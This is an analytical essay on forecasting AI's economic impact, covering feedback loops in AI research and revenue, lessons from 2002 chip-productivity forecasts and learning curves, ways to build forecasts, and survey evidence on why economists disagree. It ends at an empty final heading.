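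The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on the return to research.

| Return to research | Where it comes from | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year, research effort grows 5-fold | 23% |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.2 to 1.9 | Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, three fields of AI research | 13% to 8% |
| 2.1 | Algorithms improve 10-fold a year, research effort grows 3-fold | 7% |

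The first row is a reasonable possibility, because OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of compute going to internal coding assistants suggests that research effort now grows faster than threefold. Ho and Whitfill's range comes from historical data. Their article also gives the value of 0.95 for OpenAI that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use, so its estimates fall on both sides of 1. The loop is strong enough to cross the threshold only when the highest estimate of AI's contribution is combined with a high return to research.

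But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If AI's help with research was negligible until the last 8 points, the fourfold gain averages 17 percent a point over those 8, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues agree that AI companies haven't reached the threshold, but they expect newer systems to come close.

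Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the gain from spending by multiplying the share of research budgets spent on running AI researchers by a factor that measures the extent to which better models can substitute for more copies. Older studies put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3, so a 15 percent gain would require companies to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI. No company publishes this share, but it would be a useful warning sign.

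AI may also help with only part of the work, in which case progress would speed up only briefly. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute use to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient.

A lasting acceleration might still do little for the economy. Work in programming and mathematics is easy to check, so AI could improve quickly in those fields and at optimising its own training, but slowly at less structured work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

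Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all AI research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way. They acknowledge that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Small experiments predict some results at large scale, but nobody has established how far this holds for new kinds of algorithm.

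### The economic loop

More capable AI can also generate the money that funds its further improvement, as it does in GATE. This feedback loop can run through a whole economy or through one AI company's revenue.

The loop may already be fairly strong within AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that each year these companies' revenue has grown about threefold and the capabilities index has risen by about 14 points. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, each point added 8 percent to revenue. Multiplying that 8 percent by 6.5 gives the economic loop a strength of about 0.5. The research loop has a strength of about 0.6 at the 9 percent estimate, so the two add up to slightly more than 1.

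This sum is generous because it relies on the Anthropic staff survey and attributes sales to better models even though marketing, new customers and additional chips also contributed. AI companies also get most of their money from investors, whose confidence could change quickly.

Carpinelli and colleagues offer some support for continued investment. They calculate that, at current prices and rates of use, services from new data centres could soon contribute about as much to GDP as investment in them has. But hardware needs replacing quickly and future demand is uncertain, so the data centres could also become a financial risk.

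The loop through the whole economy is far weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. If the index gains 42 points over those three years, each point adds about 0.02 percent to output. Each point would have to add about 15 percent for the economic loop to sustain an acceleration by itself. So for now, the loop works mainly by giving AI companies a larger share of the economy's spending, and that share can't keep rising at the current pace for many more years.

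### Several loops together

Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration may sustain one together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and extra output pays for further research. In this model, growth becomes explosive when the combined effect of these links outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

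Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software raises yearly progress in software by 0.6 percent and in hardware by 0.5 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in hardware raises progress in hardware by 0.6 percent and in software by 0.5 percent. Progress accelerates only if it rises by more than 1 percent, so improving software alone is not enough. But if both improve by 1 percent, progress in each rises by 1.1 percent. For larger networks, Davidson and colleagues derive a similar condition, that the dominant eigenvalue of the table of these effects must exceed 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly a balanced improvement in every sector feeds back into further progress.

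In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors sends output towards infinity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation of the others advances quickly enough. Because the simulation starts with software research already automated, forecasters can't use it to predict when, or whether, that will happen.

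Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a feedback loop can sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These estimates are based on related work by two of the same researchers. The most promising loops therefore need factories, which take years to build. In a review of growth theory, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of producing more machines, but might not if only research were automated.

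### How fast can a feedback loop run?

In many of these models, capability or output becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody expects that to happen, and Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even approaching it requires more than a strong feedback loop. The time needed for each round of improvement must also shrink towards zero. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years. If no round can take less than three months, about the length of a long training run today, only four rounds fit into the same two years. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but capability and output would not become infinite at any finite date.

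Training runs may get shorter as algorithms improve, and developers can upgrade an existing model instead of training a new one. Making chips and building power stations are harder to speed up. A projection that reaches infinity in six years is therefore better read as a sign that growth would accelerate until some delay or shortage limited it.

More researchers can't shorten every delay, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard growth models miss this limit by assuming that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. If a tenth of a project must happen in sequence, no number of researchers can finish it more than ten times as fast as one could. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological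 explosion, but probably later than the standard models imply.

This objection applies to the estimated returns of 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Past data on the returns to hiring a few more people are weak evidence about the returns to a research workforce a thousand times as large.

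## Is it sound to put a technology trend into an economic forecast?

Economists have built technology trends into growth forecasts before. In 2002, two teams used the expected progress of computer chips to project US productivity over the following decade, and their projections can now be checked against later data. Other researchers have tested how well past trends predict the cost of solar panels and dozens of other technologies.

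### Computer chips and productivity

Output per hour in the United States grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by 2.4 percent a year from 1995 to 2000. Chips also began to improve faster in the mid-1990s, when manufacturers went from releasing a new generation about every three years to about every two. Computer prices fell faster, and firms bought many more computers.

To judge whether this would last, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (*Projecting Productivity Growth*, 2002) used the semiconductor industry's own roadmap, in which a consortium of industry associations forecast a two-year cycle until 2003 and a three-year cycle after that.

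| | Pessimistic | Base case | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between chip generations | 3 years | 2 years, then 3 | 2 years |
| Yearly TFP growth in making information technology (IT) | 7.4% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| TFP growth added by the rest of the economy | 0.08 points | 0.20 points | 0.29 points |
| Yearly growth in the quality of capital | 0.84% | 1.75% | 2.45% |
| *Resulting growth in output per hour* | 1.33% | 2.21% | 2.92% |

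In the base case, output per hour grows each year by

(0.75 − 0.09 + 0.15 + 0.45 + 0.20) / 0.656 = 2.2 percent.

The 0.75 comes from the quality of capital, which rises when firms shift spending towards assets such as computers that yield more per dollar each year. The 0.09 is a drag from the fixed supply of land, and the 0.15 comes from a better-educated workforce. IT production contributes 0.45, because it makes up 5.1 percent of output and its productivity grows by 8.8 percent a year. The 0.20 is productivity growth in the rest of the economy. Dividing by 0.656 accounts for the extra capital that firms build up as output grows.

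Faster productivity growth in making IT accounts for only 0.22 points of the 1.59-point gap between the optimistic and pessimistic projections, and faster growth in the rest of the economy accounts for 0.32. The other 1.05 points come from assumptions about what firms buy. Cheaper chips encourage firms to buy computers, but Jorgenson and colleagues did not calculate by how much. They took the figures for chips and for investment from the same past periods.

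Oliner and Sichel (2002) connected the two more closely in *Information Technology and Productivity*. They divided business into five sectors, including one that makes chips, and inferred each sector's productivity from its prices. If chips get cheaper while wages and other costs stay the same, chip makers must be producing more with the same resources. In the long run of their model, these productivity gains determine how much capital firms accumulate.

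Oliner and Sichel assumed that chip prices would fall by 31 to 38 percentage points a year relative to most other prices, compared with 45 points from 1996 to 2001. They projected productivity growth of 2.0 to 2.8 percent a year, about three quarters of it from making and using IT. They called these figures "structured guesses". Productivity growth would exceed 3 percent if chip and computer prices kept falling at the recent pace and chip makers' share of output kept rising. Growth would be 1.5 to 1.75 percent if prices fell only at their historical average rate and chips' and computers' shares of output returned to their early-1990s levels.

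### How the projections turned out

Chip makers did better than their roadmap. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) reports that from 2003 to 2012 the industry took an average of 2.3 years, and Intel took two, to make the smallest feature on a chip 30 percent narrower, which halves the feature's area.

Productivity also did better at first, growing by 3.1 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, above even the optimistic scenario, as Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007) report in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*. They had already raised their ten-year projection from 2.2 to 2.6 percent in *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?*, and in 2007 they put it at 2.5 percent. They saw little evidence that the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s would return.

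Slow productivity growth had already returned. Byrne and colleagues find that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew 3.06 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.56 percent from 2004 to 2012, the same rate as from 1974 to 1995. If growth from 2002 to 2004 matched the 1995 to 2004 average, growth over the ten years after the 2002 projections averaged about 1.9 percent a year. That is slightly below Oliner and Sichel's range and well below the base case of Jorgenson and colleagues, which is about 2.4 percent on the same measure. The financial crisis probably reduced growth, but the slowdown began before it.

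Even the early success had little to do with chips. Productivity grew faster in both the late 1990s and 2000 to 2005 than it had from 1973 to 1995. IT accounted for almost 80 percent of the increase in the first period but only 24 percent in the second. Meanwhile, yearly growth in IT investment fell from 22 percent to less than 2 percent.

Oliner and Sichel had expected IT to contribute 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth. From 2004 to 2012, it contributed 0.64. Shrinking components no longer increased chip speeds as much, because faster chips ran too hot, and from 2006 Intel put several processor cores on each chip instead. American companies also moved much of their production abroad. The share of US business output that came from making computers, communication equipment and chips fell by more than 70 percent from its peak in 2000. Productivity growth outside the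 IT industries also fell, by nearly as much as IT's contribution did.

The economists forecast the technology well, if slightly cautiously, but still forecast productivity poorly. Someone who knew in 2002 that the two-year cycle would continue would have chosen the optimistic scenario, which was the least accurate of the three for 2004 to 2012.

### How far ahead do cost trends hold?

Technology trends can be quite reliable. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested cost trends for 53 technologies by extrapolating from the data available at past dates and comparing the results with what happened. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast, the errors for many technologies followed the same statistical distribution. A forecaster can therefore use the record of other technologies to estimate the likely error for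 a new one.

In a simplified version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The forecaster estimates the fixed amount from the past *m* years. If *K* is the typical size of a shock, the variance of the forecast error after *t* years is

*K*<sup>2</sup> × (*t* + *t*<sup>2</sup>/*m*).

The *t* term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The *t*<sup>2</sup>/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend, an error that repeats every year. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) if shocks are usually about 15 percent.

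| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | 2.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 20 | 4.5-fold | 2.6-fold |

A short record adds little error to next year's forecast but a good deal to a forecast twenty years ahead. Farmer and Lafond also allow shocks in neighbouring years to be related, and errors grow faster if good years tend to follow good years. Any such test may leave out failed technologies, because long cost records exist mainly for technologies that companies kept making.

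Forecasters who ignore a trend can be very wrong. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) compared more than 2,900 projections of solar costs with actual costs from 2010 to 2020. On average, energy modellers expected the cost of a solar installation to fall by 2.6 percent a year, and none expected more than 6 percent. It fell by about 15 percent a year. At these rates, an installation that cost $100 at the start would cost $77 after ten years by the average projection and $54 by the most optimistic, but the actual cost was about $20.

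Way and colleagues make their own forecasts with methods that they and others have tested on the past costs of more than 50 technologies. They give a range of probable costs instead of a single path. A range is needed because costs sometimes depart abruptly from the trend. pv magazine describes a comparison of 40 studies with 150 scenarios for solar, wind and battery costs. A few studies matched the fall in the price of large solar plants from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the steep drop that followed when polysilicon, the main raw material, suddenly became cheap.

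### Nordhaus's objection to learning curves

A forecaster can extrapolate a falling cost without knowing why it falls. Many energy modellers go further and use a learning curve, in which cost drops by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. This makes technical progress endogenous, since a subsidy that raises production of solar panels also lowers their later cost.

In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), the economist William Nordhaus argues that this is dangerous because the data cannot separate the effect of learning through production from progress that would have happened anyway. Suppose a product's cost falls by 20 percent a year while total past production grows by 40 percent, with both rates in logarithms. A learning curve attributes the whole fall to production, so each 1 percent of extra production seems to cut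 the cost by 0.5 percent. If half of the fall really comes from outside advances, such as better materials from another industry, the true effect is 0.25 percent. Cheaper products also sell better, so the falling cost causes part of the growth in production.

The two explanations fit the past equally well but imply different effects of policy. If a subsidy doubled production growth to 80 percent a year, the learning curve would predict that cost falls by 40 percent a year. With the true learning effect of 0.25, cost would fall by 30 percent a year (10 points from outside advances and 20 from learning).

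Nordhaus shows that estimates of learning rates are usually too high and change with the statistical method. The error does most harm in models that search for the best investment plan, because they favour whichever technology has the most exaggerated learning rate, since producing more of it now appears to pay for itself later. GATE's planner could make a similar mistake with compute. If Epoch AI has overestimated how much automation extra compute will bring, the planner buys too much compute, which may be one reason it would have invested $25 trillion in 2025.

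One reply is that the cause matters less when the aim is only to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time alone. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. An earlier comparison, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found that production predicted slightly better than time. But this reply holds only while production keeps growing at its usual rate, and a forecaster most needs to know the cause when that rate changes.

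Better evidence comes from cases in which production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) examines American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered what it needed largely regardless of price. The paper attributes roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to progress over time. A curve that attributes the whole fall to experience would therefore overstate its effect about twofold.

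### What carries over to AI

The falling price of compute closely resembles these cases. Buyers pay for chips, engineers can measure their speed, and the record goes back decades. A forecaster could extrapolate hardware price-performance and use the forecast errors for other technologies to set a reasonable range. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to extrapolate, because nobody sells it separately and researchers' estimates of its growth differ widely.

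Forecasters have no comparable record of how growth in compute leads to newly automated tasks. A solar panel in 2020 produced electricity just as one in 2010 did, so energy researchers could compare the cost of one product over time. Forecasters of automation have to predict when AI will do work that it has never done. Nobody has a yearly count of the tasks that AI can do profitably, let alone similar counts for several technologies that could be used to test a forecasting method. Nor can anyone use past cases to check how much compute full automation is assumed to require.

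The economists of 2002 didn't have to predict what computers would be able to do, because they multiplied the industry's share of output by its productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey used the same kind of calculation to get an upper bound of 4 percentage points for AI's contribution to US growth in 2025, but Carollo and colleagues judge AI's effect on productivity to be small so far.

Adjusting prices for quality is part of the difficulty, and it also troubled economists who studied chips. According to the official US index, microprocessor prices hardly fell in 2012. Federal Reserve staff built an alternative index from Intel's launch prices and performance tests, and it fell by 36 percent a year from 2006 to 2011. If experts can differ that much about the price of a standard component, they will find it even harder to agree on the price of "a unit of AI".

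### Arguments for letting AI improve

A forecaster who holds AI fixed is predicting that progress stops now. For hardware, this is clearly worse than extrapolating. If price-performance keeps improving 1.5-fold a year, a forecaster who assumes no change is wrong by a factor of 7.6 after five years. With five years of data and the shocks assumed above, a forecaster who follows the trend is typically wrong by a factor of 1.6. The solar projections went wrong in much the same way, even though the modellers expected some improvement.

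The comparison is less clear for the economy as a whole, because doubling what AI can do might have little effect on GDP for several years. But assuming that AI's capabilities stay fixed becomes harder to defend as the forecast gets longer.

The second argument is that leaving out capability growth can make a forecast inconsistent. Many forecasters count spending on data centres in GDP but assume that the AI those data centres produce will be no better than today's. If that were true, many investors would lose money, spending would fall and the forecast for investment would be wrong. Forecasters should at least be able to explain what buyers expect to gain from $725 billion of equipment.

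Heavy investment in data centres does not prove that AI capability will rise, because companies can use new data centres to serve more customers with existing models. Investors can also be wrong. After 2000, IT investment almost stopped growing, yet productivity grew faster for several years. A forecast of productivity growth based on each year's IT investment would have been too high in 2000 and too low soon afterwards.

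### Arguments against

Nordhaus's objection is stronger for AI than for solar panels, because compute has grown alongside algorithms, data and research staff. The main reason to link capability to compute is to predict what happens when spending slows, but the data support that prediction least.

Errors also multiply along the chain from spending to output. Suppose a forecaster estimates three links and is typically wrong by a factor of two on each. The combined error is typically about 3.3-fold if the errors are unrelated, and eightfold if they all go in the same direction. Leaving a link out doesn't remove this uncertainty, because assuming that AI stays the same can be just as wrong. But a long calculation can give a false impression of precision, particularly if its author reports only the central result.

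A productivity forecast that reports its uncertainty honestly can have a wide range. Byrne and colleagues use a model of US productivity with about 30 parameters. Productivity grows by 1.8 percent a year with every parameter at its midpoint, 0.9 percent with all of them at their lower bounds, and 2.8 percent with all at their upper bounds. They also cite a purely statistical forecast by James Kahn and Robert Rich, whose 75 percent range for growth five years ahead runs from just below zero to about 4 percent. Neither model includes a machine that might take over most human work.

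Another objection is that trends depend on policy and prices. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in past data may break down when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. Jorgenson and colleagues attribute the faster chip cycle of 1995 to stronger competition, a change nobody could have predicted by extending the earlier trend. AI developers increased their compute while investors were eager and chips were available, so their past growth is weak evidence about what they would do under export controls, high interest rates or strict safety rules.

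Official forecasters have a practical reason for caution: governments plan taxes and spending around their projections, and large revisions disrupt those plans. Between January 1997 and January 2001, the CBO raised its ten-year forecast for nonfarm business productivity growth from 1.2 percent a year to 2.7 percent. Over the same period, its projection for the 2007 federal budget went from a deficit of $278 billion to a surplus of $573 billion. Jorgenson and colleagues attribute much of that improvement to the better productivity outlook. An agency that revised its projections after every new AI model could cause swings of this size every few months.

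But leaving out technology trends did not give the CBO a stable baseline. Its 1997 projection included no such trend and missed the acceleration. The CBO then raised its projection to a peak a few years before growth slowed. Even estimates of past growth kept changing. US statisticians first estimated productivity growth for 1996 at 0.8 percent, then raised the estimate to 1.9 percent a year later and eventually to 2.7 percent.

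### Four ways to build the forecast

Forecasters can respond to these arguments in several ways, and the best one depends on the forecast's horizon and purpose.

| Design | Data it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Current uses of AI, savings per task and adoption | Too low if AI keeps improving |
| Weighted scenarios | A few capability paths and a probability for each | Arbitrary probabilities that decide the result |
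| Separate capability model feeding an economic model | A record of capability over time, and its effect on the cost and range of real work | A wrong conversion from capability to work; no feedback from the economy |
| Full integration | All of the above, plus returns to research and the behaviour of investors | One wrong parameter affects everything through the feedback |

A *fixed baseline* suits a budget forecast for the next year or two. Its inputs come from surveys and experiments, and an agency can update them on a set date each year. A ten-year forecast that uses a fixed baseline also needs at least one projection in which AI improves. Otherwise, readers may think the forecast found that AI will have little effect, when this was only assumed for convenience.

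With *weighted scenarios*, the probabilities can matter more than the economics. Take the scenarios of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, in which AI raises GDP in 2030 by 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent, and suppose a forecaster gives them probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The average gain is

0.6 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 8.3 + 0.1 × 32.4 = 6.7 percent.

If the forecaster moves ten points of probability from the modest scenario to the extreme one, the average rises to 9.8 percent, but the median stays at 1.6 percent until the modest scenario's probability drops below half. An agency that reports the median could therefore give a gain of 1.6 percent, while a pension fund that calculates an average return from the same scenarios would use a figure four times as high. Both figures are valid, but each institution should say which one it is using. Jorgenson and colleagues assigned no probabilities to their three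 scenarios, so readers took the base case as the prediction.

A *separate capability model* lets researchers test each uncertain step on its own. A technical team could forecast the cost at which AI will reliably complete certain kinds of work, with a range based on past errors. Economists would then run many paths from that range through their own model. After two years, both teams could see whether an error in the GDP forecast came from the technology forecast or the economic model. Because the chip and productivity forecasts of 2002 were separate, researchers could later see that only the productivity forecasts were unsound.

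Most of the data this design needs are missing, but researchers could collect them. They would have to give the same paid tasks to successive AI models every year, record the full cost of acceptable work, including human checking, and add new tasks as AI becomes able to do them. Merali's experiments are a start, but they are too small and cover too few kinds of work. Until such a record exists, the conversion from capability to work remains a guess. The design also leaves out the economy's effect on AI capability. If AI sells badly and investors withdraw, the capability forecast will be too high unless the technical team reruns it with lower spending.

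*Full integration*, as in GATE, includes that feedback, and also magnifies mistakes. Suppose every 1 percent of extra output leads, through investment and better AI, to another *s* percent. An initial error then grows by a factor of

1 + *s* + *s*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *s*).

The error doubles if *s* is 0.5 and grows tenfold if *s* is 0.9. If *s* is 1 or more, the formula sets no limit on it. Small mistakes therefore cause the largest errors in models where feedback matters most.

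If an integrated model's dates are wrong, its policy comparisons can also be unreliable, because errors often don't cancel out when one run is subtracted from another. Suppose a policy cuts the growth of effective compute from 10-fold to about 3-fold a year. This would delay full automation by about 7 years if it requires a training run of 10<sup>33</sup> operations, and by about 15 years if it requires 10<sup>41</sup>. Epoch AI's range for the requirement includes both, so the estimated effect of the policy is as uncertain as the date of full automation.

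## How much of the gap in conclusions does capability growth explain?

Better models of capability growth would narrow the range of economic forecasts only if forecasters disagree mainly about capability. After compiling his table of forecasts, Cunningham wrote in November 2025, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In March 2026, Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and thirteen co-authors quoted that sentence in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, but their survey of economists and other groups led them to the opposite conclusion.

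### The evidence in Cunningham's table

Cunningham thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. He considers three economic questions less important: how much AI has affected the economy so far, how fast firms will adopt it, and how easily it can replace services that people provide. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), he had already listed "more bottom-up modelling of capabilities growth" among the needs that kept coming up at an AI conference.

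The forecasts in Cunningham's table fit his claim. None of the fourteen falls between 2.8 percentage points of extra annual growth (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) and 18 points (Korinek and Suh). The only forecasts above that gap come from Korinek and Suh and from Epoch AI, who are also the only forecasters to assume that AI will eventually do every task. Acemoglu, at the bottom of the range, accepts that such AI would produce huge productivity gains but doubts that it is near.

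Forecasters who discuss the growth of compute also predict more economic growth. In Cunningham's summaries, the five of fourteen who discuss it forecast between 1.5 and 30 percentage points, while the other nine forecast between 0.07 and 1.3. But some of the five don't use compute growth in their calculations. Goldman Sachs mentions that training compute doubles every six months, yet assumes that the difficulty of tasks AI can handle stays fixed. Baily and his co-authors assume that AI makes cognitive workers, who account for about 60 percent of the economy, 30 percent more productive over ten years. That gives 1.8 points a year, and they add one more for faster innovation. Forecasters who are optimistic about AI for other reasons may be more likely to write about compute.

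Part of the range comes from the difference between a model's output and its author's own forecast, not from disagreement between people. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, who does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Erdil says that the model produces such growth with some reasonable inputs, but that the model may be wrong.

### Three levels of AI in 2030

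Karger and colleagues asked people for growth forecasts at several levels of AI capability. The answers show how a person's forecast would change with different beliefs about AI, which a table of published forecasts can't show. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

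Respondents first gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| Progress by 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Economists' median forecast of yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
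| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving anywhere that people can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Outperforming all freelance software engineers and paralegals; helping in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Even the slow scenario requires better AI than the 2023 tools on which Acemoglu's estimate of savings per task is based. Judging by METR's latest time horizons, AI may already meet the scenario's standard for software, though METR's tasks are not freelance jobs and don't involve robots.

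Weighting the growth forecasts by the probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47 percent.

This is close to 2.5 percent, the economists' median forecast when they took everything into account. (Medians don't have to average out, so the match is only a rough check.) Economists put a 61 percent chance on moderate or rapid AI progress, but they still predict ordinary growth because they expect better AI to add little. Their median forecast would be only 1.3 percentage points higher if they were certain of rapid progress than if they were certain of slow progress.

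AI experts expect more growth from rapid progress, particularly in the long run, but far less than GATE produces. The brackets in the table give the medians of respondents' 10th and 90th percentile estimates.

| Forecast of yearly GDP growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, everything considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2025–2029, rapid progress | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) | 3.7% (2.2 to 6.5) | 3.7% (2.0 to 6.0) |
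| 2045–2049, everything considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2045–2049, rapid progress | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |

The reasons economists gave were mostly about the economy, according to the survey's own summary. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back. Respondents with overall growth forecasts in the top fifth tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

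Economists expect slow adoption even if AI progresses rapidly. In a scenario where AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030, they expect generative AI to assist with only 24 percent of working hours that year, up from about 3 percent in 2024.

### Splitting the disagreement

Karger and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in growth forecasts comes from beliefs about AI and how much from beliefs about the economy. Respondents gave low, middle and high estimates of growth twice, once across all scenarios and once assuming rapid AI progress. To capture each person's uncertainty, Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of three estimates. They had no such ranges for slow or moderate progress, so they merged these into a single scenario and inferred the forecast for it that would make each person's other answers consistent. They excluded people whose answers could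 not be reconciled, which removed 7 percent of the economists and 22 percent of the AI experts from the analysis of growth up to 2029.

The next step is to imagine picking a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's bell curve. The variance of the resulting growth rate has four parts: each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, disagreement among forecasters about which one will, each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and disagreement among forecasters about that growth.

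Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters, A and B. A puts the chance of rapid progress at 40 percent, and expects growth of 8 percent with it and 2 percent without it. B puts the chance at 10 percent, and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it. Averaged over both scenarios, A expects growth of 4.4 percent and B about 2.8 percent. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 11 percent of the total variance, and disagreement about growth within scenarios accounts for 3 percent. The remaining 86 percent or so comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. The method can therefore produce results that support Cunningham, but the real forecasts do not support him.

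| Share of variance in forecasts of GDP growth | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 | AI experts, 2025–2029 | AI experts, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 79.7% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 3.3% |
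| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

In economists' forecasts up to 2029, disagreement about AI's economic effects is about fifty times as large as disagreement about AI's progress. Most of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts rather than from either kind of disagreement.

The figure of 0.3 percent is so small because economists expect similar growth in every scenario. In this method, disagreement about AI's progress contributes

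variance of the probability of rapid progress × (extra growth with rapid progress)<sup>2</sup>.

Economists expect economic growth to be about one percentage point higher with rapid AI progress than without it. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter at 20 percent or more. Moving from 6.7 to 20 percent raises an economist's overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth after rapid progress vary much more, with a quarter expecting 2.9 percent or less and a quarter expecting 4.5 percent or more.

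Because the extra growth is squared, disagreement about AI matters much more when people expect rapid progress to add a lot to growth. Suppose economists expected it to add 10 points instead of one. Their existing probabilities would then produce about 100 times as much variance, roughly twice the variance from their present disagreement about growth within scenarios. The two would be equal at about 7 points. In practice, economists would probably also disagree more about the size of such a large effect. People who expect AI to transform the economy therefore have good reason to think capability is the main issue, while people who expect small effects can differ widely about AI and still make similar forecasts.

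### Disagreement about AI that the survey could miss

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they count as economic disagreement may be disagreement about AI. Each scenario combines abilities in research, writing, software and robotics, so two people who choose the same one may imagine different machines. They may also disagree about how far AI will exceed the minimum for rapid progress. Karger and colleagues think this matters little because when respondents departed from the scenarios in their written explanations, they mostly did so in the same way, with faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

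Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 2.0 percent with slow progress and 2.6 percent with moderate progress. They will still make different forecasts for the merged scenario if one thinks slow progress is more likely than the other does, and the method counts this as disagreement about the economy. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 17 and 60 percent, and that range is wide enough to change the merged forecast by about 0.3 points. A rough correction raises the share of variance due to disagreement about AI progress from 0.3 to about 2 percent, and lowers the share due to disagreement about its effects from 16 to about 14 percent. Disagreement about effects then explains six or seven times as much of the variance as disagreement about AI progress, instead of fifty times as much.

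A more serious problem is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth forecasts cover 2025 to 2029. AI that first outperforms people in 2030 can't have done much for growth in the preceding years. The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 leave plenty of time for effects to appear, but the scenarios don't specify any progress after 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different AI by 2045, and that difference is counted as disagreement about the economy. Neither period isolates what economists expect the same AI to do to growth once firms have had time to use it.

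Karger and colleagues also cap growth at 10 percent when they pool the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers don't dominate the variance. Growth of 30 percent counts as 10 percent. The cap is reasonable for describing what typical economists expect, but it removes most of the range that Cunningham was trying to explain. And the survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn respondents' forecasts towards them.

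### Do the two claims conflict?

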